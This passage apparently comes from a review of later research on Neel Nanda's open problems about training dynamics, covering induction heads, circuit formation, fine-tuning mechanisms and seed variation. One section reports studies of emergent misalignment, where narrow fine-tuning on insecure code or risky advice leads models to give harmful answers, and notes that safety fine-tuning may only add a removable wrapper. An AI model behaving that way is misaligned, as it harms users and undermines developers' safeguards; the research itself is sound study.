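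The same runs partly answer problem 5.13. Head 3 learned fastest when trained alone and was also the first to emerge in the full network. Head 1 emerged second, although it was only the third slowest when trained alone. Learning speed therefore predicted which head emerged first but not the order after that, perhaps because the heads affect one another. This prediction required training each head separately, whereas Nanda wanted to know whether the composition between heads at the start of training predicts which will pair up. He also asked whether a pair copied into a new network would still be the first to compose. No one seems to have tested either question.

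*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) compares two possible early signals that induction heads are forming (5.12). One is the usual induction score of each head, and the other is how closely the losses on different tokens move together when the weights vary slightly. In a small transformer with frequent checkpoints, the induction score began to rise just before the second signal did, but it gives little warning because it rises as the heads form.

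### Induction heads in public models

The induction result has replicated well. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, over 300 billion tokens of training. Induction heads emerged in most models soon after 2 billion tokens. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports a sharp rise in induction in seven Pythia models at around step 1,000 of 143,000, which is also about 2 billion tokens.

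Pythia's checkpoints are better evidence for the timing of the change than for its shape. There are none between steps 512 and 1,000, and later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. The window that Olsson and colleagues described would contain one or two checkpoints.

The timing also depends on the training data. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compares three models that use about a billion parameters per token. The induction circuit reached its final size after about 6 billion training tokens in Pythia, but after 20–23 billion in OLMo and OLMoE, which were trained on a different dataset.

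### Circuits that form gradually

The same three models provide a test of Nanda's prediction that most circuits form suddenly. Many heads in language models learn to attend to the first token of the text when they have nothing useful to attend to, a pattern called an attention sink. This pattern developed suddenly in OLMo, reaching its halfway point at 264 billion tokens. It developed gradually in Pythia and in OLMoE, which sends each token through only some of its weights. OLMoE was trained on the same data as OLMo and reached the halfway point at 419 billion tokens.

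Function-vector heads, which carry a compact description of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, also develop gradually. In Pythia they appeared at around step 16,000 and kept getting stronger until the end of training. Many of them began as induction heads, according to *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, so the same head can change suddenly and then slowly.

Results for individual features are harder to interpret. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* tracked features through training using crosscoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and compare checkpoints. Most features began to form around the same point in training, and more complex ones came later. This doesn't show that each feature formed suddenly, because features can begin together and still grow slowly. Nanda had also asked about neurons in his own toy models.

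Nanda's prediction looks too strong. Induction heads form suddenly in every family of models examined so far, but attention sinks do so only in some, and function-vector heads don't seem to do so at all.

### Indirect object identification

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI), and its circuit is one of the best understood in language models. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others pass this information to name-mover heads, which copy the remaining name to the output. The tracker page *Analysing Training Dynamics* warns that the task might not have a phase change.

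At each Pythia checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, as the models improved on the task or just before. Copy-suppression heads, which in Pythia lower the score of the repeated name, appeared over the same period, but at different speeds in different models. The heads and the ability develop together, though Tigges and colleagues did not measure how sudden either change was.

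Sudden changes still occurred afterwards. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over its role, the circuit kept using the same method, and performance hardly changed. So phase changes can happen inside a circuit with little effect even on the score for the circuit's task.

*Detection Without Suppression* reports that in 15 training runs, accuracy on IOI fell below chance before it recovered. At the low point, Pythia-160M was right only 41% of the time, though a probe on its internal activity could detect with 99% accuracy whether a name was repeated. The probe result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a probe reached about 89% on a network with random weights. An intervention is more convincing. Replacing the second "John" with a name that had not occurred before helped the model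 during the dip and hurt it badly after the recovery. Repetition therefore pushes the model towards the repeated name at first and away from it later, a reversal that a search for a single upward jump would miss.

Models learn other simple tasks at similar points in training (5.28). Tigges and colleagues asked models to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and models gained this ability immediately after induction heads formed. Accuracy at learning a task from a few examples also began to improve when induction heads appeared, but then rose gradually for the rest of training.

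### Many small jumps and smooth scaling laws

Scaling laws describe how a language model's loss falls smoothly and predictably as its size, data or computing power grows. In Problem 5.31, Nanda asks whether this smoothness is an average over many tiny jumps.

The *quantization model* of Michaud and colleagues (2023) shows how a smooth loss curve could be made up of many sudden jumps. Suppose that language consists of separate skills, each of which a model either has or lacks, and that the model learns the most frequently used ones first. If the k-th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1), the loss that remains after n skills is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. This is a power law, the form that scaling laws take, even though the model learns each skill in one jump. With α = 1, learning the 101st skill removes only about 1% of the remaining avoidable loss, which would be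 hard to see on the curve.

Tigges and colleagues consider their results evidence for this model because Pythia models of different sizes, trained on the same data, learned the same tasks at similar times. The evidence is indirect, since they did not measure how often the training text requires each task.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for the small jumps directly. They first found the directions in which the loss surface curves most sharply. For each direction b and each example x, they then estimated how much of the change in loss came from the weights moving that way. To a first approximation, this is

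⟨b, ∇L(x)⟩ · ⟨b, Δθ⟩

where ∇L(x) is the slope of the loss on that example, Δθ is the change in the weights, and the angle brackets measure how far each points along b. They added a correction for curvature and grouped examples whose losses changed at similar times.

In a network learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits but didn't isolate carrying. At most 51% of the examples in any group involved a carry, while one group found with the new method reached 97%. More than a third of the new method's groups had a breakthrough after the overall loss curve had flattened, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. The researchers then trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and found groups that matched grammatical patterns, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Loss along single directions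 changed suddenly for these groups, even though their ordinary loss curves were smooth.

Kangaslahti and colleagues say this supports Nanda's speculation that phase transitions are everywhere. It does show that a smooth curve can hide separate episodes of learning. But they define a breakthrough as the point where a curve accelerates most, and any curve that bends has such a point, even if the bend is gentle. Their count is therefore better evidence of when groups of examples improve than of how suddenly they improve. They also did not test whether the episodes add up to a scaling law, which would require models of several sizes.

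### When the metric makes the jump

A jump can also come from the way researchers score a model. Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, and the model's chance of getting each one right improves steadily:

| Accuracy per token | Chance of ten correct tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |

Someone who saw only the right-hand column might report that the ability emerged suddenly near the end. This is why Nanda was less impressed by phase changes that appear only in accuracy.

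How abrupt a change looks also depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. Function-vector heads strengthen slowly from step 16,000 to step 143,000, a period that takes up 89% of a linear axis. On a logarithmic axis starting at step 1, the same period takes up 18%, and the strengthening looks much more like a jump.

The objection is most serious for benchmarks (5.30), which usually score an answer as either right or wrong. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) examined tasks on which larger models seem to improve suddenly, and found that models learn them gradually during training. The objection applies much less to induction heads, because their jump appears in the loss itself, and Singh and colleagues could shorten or remove it by changing what the network had to learn while keeping the metric the same.

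## Fine-tuning and differences between training runs

Most of the remaining problems compare a trained network with either a fine-tuned version of it or a network from a separate training run. Later work has answered one of these 12 problems and parts of nine others.

| Problem | Question | Rating | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.15 | What happens inside a toy model of fine-tuning? | C | Answered |
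| 5.16 | Does fine-tuning harm specific abilities or all of them? | A | Partly answered |
| 5.17 | Which parts of the model matter more on the new text? | B | Partly answered |
| (none) | Does copying activity between the old and new models show which parts changed? | B | Answered |
| 5.18 | Does fine-tuning overwrite neurons? | B | Partly answered |
| 5.19 | What else is going on mechanistically? | A-C | Partly answered |
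| 5.20 | Are there phase changes during fine-tuning? | B-C | Partly answered |
| 5.32 | How similar are the outputs of models that differ only in their seed? | A-B | Partly answered |
| 5.33 | How similar are they on algorithmic tasks? | B | Partly answered |
| 5.34 | Do other models perform IOI in the same way? | A-B | Partly answered |
| 5.35 | Can a smaller model do anything that a larger one can't? | B | Partly answered |
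| 5.36 | Does Git Re-Basin work on modular addition? | B | No work found |
| 5.37 | Is there a task with known circuits on which it does work? | C-D | No work found |

All the ratings come from the post, including the one for the unnumbered item.

### Does fine-tuning build new circuits?

Nanda hypothesized that fine-tuning mostly rewires existing circuits and strengthens or weakens them, and seldom builds new ones. He pointed readers to two of his toy models, fine-tuned on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia with 163 checkpoints, but the main tests since then have used other models.

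Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, built a toy version of the process (5.15). They trained a small transformer to count how often the letter *a*, *b* or *c* occurs in a string, along with some other tasks. They then fine-tuned it to count only *b*, using data with a deliberate shortcut. Because *b* occurred exactly once more than *a* in each string, a network that could already count *a* could get the right answer by adding one.

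When 99.9% of the original counting questions had been about a, the network usually relied on the shortcut, doing well on new strings that had it and badly on those that didn't. Internally, the network was still counting a. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored its accuracy on a and lowered its accuracy on b. Jain and colleagues call these neurons a *wrapper*, a small local change that turns the output of an old ability into a new answer.

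The same experiment is also relevant to problems 5.18 and 5.16. For 5.18, if removing a few neurons restores performance on the old task, most of the others must still work as they did before fine-tuning. Nanda suggested comparing the texts that most strongly activate each neuron before and after fine-tuning, but Jain and colleagues did not do this. For 5.16, accuracy on the old task fell most when b had been rare in the original training, so the damage depends on how well the new task fits what the model has already learned.

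For a more realistic check, they took models that write simple children's stories, fine-tuned them to stop using plot twists, and then trained them to use twists again. Some of the models never really stopped, but two dropped to using twists in 12% of stories. This matched the rate of a control model whose original training contained no twists, which makes the comparison fair. After 300 steps of retraining, those two used twists in 69% and 81% of stories, compared with 44% for the control. The control caught up by 3,000 steps, but the fine-tuned models relearned faster, evidently because they had kept the ability. Developers also use fine-tuning to suppress dangerous behaviour. If this only adds a wrapper, later fine-tuning on an unrelated task could accidentally remove it.

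### Copying activity from the new model to the old

Activation patching is a way to find out which parts of a network account for a difference in behaviour. For example, suppose a model and its fine-tuned version are both given the prompt "The apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q. Box F contains the". The original model gives "apple" a probability of 60%, and the fine-tuned model gives it 90%. A researcher can record the output of one attention head in the fine-tuned model and substitute it at the same head in the original model while running the same prompt. If the original model now gives "apple" a probability of 85%, that head's output accounts for most of the improvement. If the probability stays at 60%, the improvement comes from other parts of the network.

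Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* on questions about the contents of seven boxes. They first found 72 heads in the language model Llama-7B that, with all the other heads ablated, matched the whole model's accuracy. Some find the right box's position in the list, others pass that position on, and the last group, the *value fetchers*, uses it to retrieve the object. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

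| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored 1% at most, so the old circuit survived, but it doesn't account for the whole gain from arithmetic training. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in the two arithmetic models directly, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72. The extra heads did the same jobs as the old ones. Fine-tuning had enlarged the circuit as well as strengthening it, which goes a little beyond Nanda's hypothesis.

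In patching experiments, copying the value fetchers' outputs from either arithmetic model into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to that model's level, and copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also helped a great deal. The value fetchers themselves may not have changed most, since they come last in the circuit and their outputs also reflect any improvement in earlier heads. But the result does show that the models still represent this information in compatible ways, because Llama-7B could use the copied outputs.

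More recent comparisons suggest the same. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) tracked circuits through fine-tuning on mathematical tasks and found that the connections changed two to three times as much as the parts they connect. Some of this gap is expected, because a part can lose several connections and still belong to the circuit. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studied anchoring, the influence of a previously mentioned number on a later estimate. The most important 5% of connections in a base model and in its instruction-tuned version overlapped by about 65%. Within one model, the circuits for low and high anchors overlapped by 66–71%, so instruction tuning changed the circuit little more than switching between low and high anchors did.

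The hypothesis has held up well, but mostly on abilities the original model already had. Llama-7B could keep track of boxes before fine-tuning, and Jain's network could already count. Fine-tuning a model on a skill unlike anything in its original training would be a harder test.

### Sudden changes during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour suddenly, at least for single predictions, although one might expect few phase changes if it mostly adjusts existing circuits (5.20). In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), the probability of one word jumped from 0.5 to 0.95 in a single step of training a 360-million-parameter model, while the prediction for another sentence drifted gradually. The study attributes the jump to the formula that converts raw scores into probabilities. The gap between the scores had supposedly been growing by only about 0.01 per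 step, but going from 0.5 to 0.95 requires it to grow by about 2.9, even with a single rival word, so the raw scores must have moved sharply too.

*Emergent misalignment* is the closest test case for Nanda's question about whether misaligned behaviour develops suddenly. It occurs when a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

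Misalignment tends to appear late in fine-tuning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained models for 40 steps to write insecure code and saved a checkpoint every five. In the seven combinations of model and seed that became misaligned, the model had learned 93% of the task, on average, by the last checkpoint before the misalignment appeared. In five of the seven, stopping early avoided the misalignment completely and kept at least 90% of the task performance. Different kinds of bad behaviour can also appear at different times. *Emergent Misalignment* tracked a model through fine-tuning on medical data and found that hallucination rose early, before malicious behaviour.

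Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested whether a sudden change in behaviour has a sudden internal counterpart. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They trained only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. At each step t they measured how sharply the adapter's path was turning, using the cosine of the angle between two changes:

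cos(vₜ₊₅ − vₜ, vₜ₋₅ − vₜ)

Here vₜ is the adapter's weights at step t. A value of −1 means the weights are moving in a straight line, and +1 means they have reversed direction.

Misaligned answers rose sharply soon after the risky training began. The path of the weights turned sharply around step 200, but this turn did not coincide with the change in behaviour and did not recur in the later phases. The sudden change was therefore in the behavioural score, which has a cut-off. An answer counted as misaligned only if another model rated its alignment below 30 out of 100 and its coherence above 50. The score would therefore miss a fall in alignment from 80 to 35 but register a smaller one from 35 to 25.

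Rao and colleagues also found that differences in answer length can mislead studies of such changes. At first, training on 40 safe examples seemed to remove the model's misalignment, and further training on risky examples couldn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

Some of the outcome of fine-tuning seems to be settled before it starts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on particular questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. This fits Nanda's view that fine-tuning works largely with what is already in the model.

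### Same model, different seed

The five Stanford GPT-2 models of each size are useful for studying path dependence because any difference between them must come from the random seed. Nanda guessed that they would learn circuits at about the same rate, and would therefore agree on easy predictions and disagree on hard ones.

Most of the evidence on outputs (5.32) comes from Pythia instead. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs, for a total of ten seeds at each of five model sizes, and found that language modelling is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. Each seed changes both the starting weights and the order of the training data, so differences between these runs cannot be attributed to one or the other.

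A standard way to compare two models' predictions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)), where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities the two models give to each possible next token x. It is zero only if the predictions are identical. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) explains why a simpler measure, the correlation between the models' scores, can mislead. Two untrained models both give nearly equal probability to every token, so their predictions agree closely, but the correlation is near zero because each model's scores differ between tokens only by random noise.

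*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared the fully trained 410-million-parameter Pythia models and found that seeds 3 and 4 diverged from the others far more than the others diverged from each other. Both runs had sudden spikes in the loss during training, so their developers could have spotted the problem without comparing outputs.

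Similar outputs don't imply similar neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, a study that Nanda co-authored, looked for neurons that respond to the same text in all five Stanford models of a given size. They recorded every neuron over 100 million tokens. For each neuron i in one model, they found its best match in each of the other four models, and subtracted the best match in a randomly rotated copy of the other model's neurons:

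excess correlation of i = average over the other models of (max ρ − max ρ_rotated)

Here ρ is the correlation between two neurons' activity. The rotated copy contains the same information spread over arbitrary mixtures of neurons, so subtracting its score removes matches that don't depend on individual neurons. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium (about 1.3%) scored above 0.5, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. The researchers acknowledge that the 0.5 cut-off is arbitrary. The neurons that passed usually had a clear role, such as responding to a comma just before the current token, to medical text or to words beginning with a certain letter.

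So models trained in the same way can behave alike while sharing few individual neurons. One possible reason is that they store the same information in different combinations of neurons, as some earlier research found in image models. The shared neurons still seem to be important. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a later study of five GPT-2 models, found that these neurons appear early in training and become steadily more common. More than 80% remain universal from one stage to the next, and deleting universal neurons clearly raises the loss.

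For indirect object identification, the evidence across model sizes is better than the evidence across seeds (5.33–5.34). The studies already described found the same kinds of head in Pythia models of different sizes and the same dip in accuracy in 15 training runs. But nobody seems to have compared the circuit across the five Stanford seeds, the comparison that interested Nanda most.

He also asked whether smaller models can do anything that larger ones can't (5.35). Larger models do worse on some tasks, a pattern called inverse scaling, but nobody seems to have done the token-by-token comparison of GPT-2 Small and Medium that he proposed.

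### Git Re-Basin and modular addition

Two networks can compute the same function with different weights. For example, a network might add the outputs of two ReLU neurons with input weights of 1 and −1, where each neuron sets negative weighted inputs to zero. For an input of 3 the neurons output 3 and 0, and for −3 they output 0 and 3, so the network computes the absolute value. A second network with the same neurons in the opposite order computes the same function. Averaging the two networks' weights makes both input weights zero, so the merged network always outputs 0. If the second network's neurons are swapped before averaging, the merged network still computes the absolute value.

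Git Re-Basin, from Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, searches for such a reordering in networks that trained separately. Calling the two sets of weights θ_A and θ_B and the reordering π, it tests the networks on the straight line

(1 − λ)θ_A + λπ(θ_B)

as λ goes from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is the amount by which the loss rises along the way. Ainsworth and colleagues got a barrier of zero between two image classifiers, and argued that once reordering is taken into account, networks often have nearly a single *basin*, a region of low loss without ridges.

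The result needed very wide networks. According to *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023), the classifiers had to be 32 times their usual width. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) found that with enough width, merging works even without reordering. Ainsworth and colleagues themselves gave a counterexample to the single-basin idea.

Nanda predicted that the method would fail on modular addition (5.36). Separate runs learn different frequencies, and reordering the neurons cannot turn one that computes cos(5x) into one that computes cos(18x).

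The closest thing to a direct test failed because of a coding error. Opus and Lu (2026), in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, trained 64 small transformers on arithmetic modulo 113 and tried to align them by reordering their neurons, as in Git Re-Basin. Their code moved each neuron's weights but not its bias, a constant that the neuron adds to its input, so the reordered networks no longer computed the same function. They missed the error because their check used the same faulty code to scramble a network and then restore it. They reported the outcome as undetermined.

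Another relevant experiment doesn't settle the question. In *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, Truong (2026) took pairs of partly trained networks, moved the direction of one network's weights step by step towards the other's, and continued training from each point. On average, more than 80% of the change from one network's final circuit frequencies to the other's happened within a single quarter of the path, so the frequencies did not blend. This looks like a boundary between two basins, as Nanda would expect, although Truong deliberately left the neurons in their original order.

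Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, joined separately trained modular-addition transformers by curved paths on which accuracy never fell below 99.85%. They conjecture that all good solutions lie in one connected region. If so, "different basins" is not quite accurate. The curved paths don't contradict Nanda's prediction, though, because it concerns straight lines.

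Nanda's reasoning may also not apply to the network in Problem 5.36, which is an MLP and has no attention heads. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) reports that a modular-addition MLP learned every frequency, while a transformer learned only a few, which depended on the seed. The network trained by He et al. also kept every frequency, with about 47 of its 512 neurons for each. If the neurons' phases are spread around the circle, most neurons in one network should have a close counterpart in another, and reordering could line them up. Git Re-Basin might then work on a wide enough MLP, and modular addition would be an answer to 5.37.
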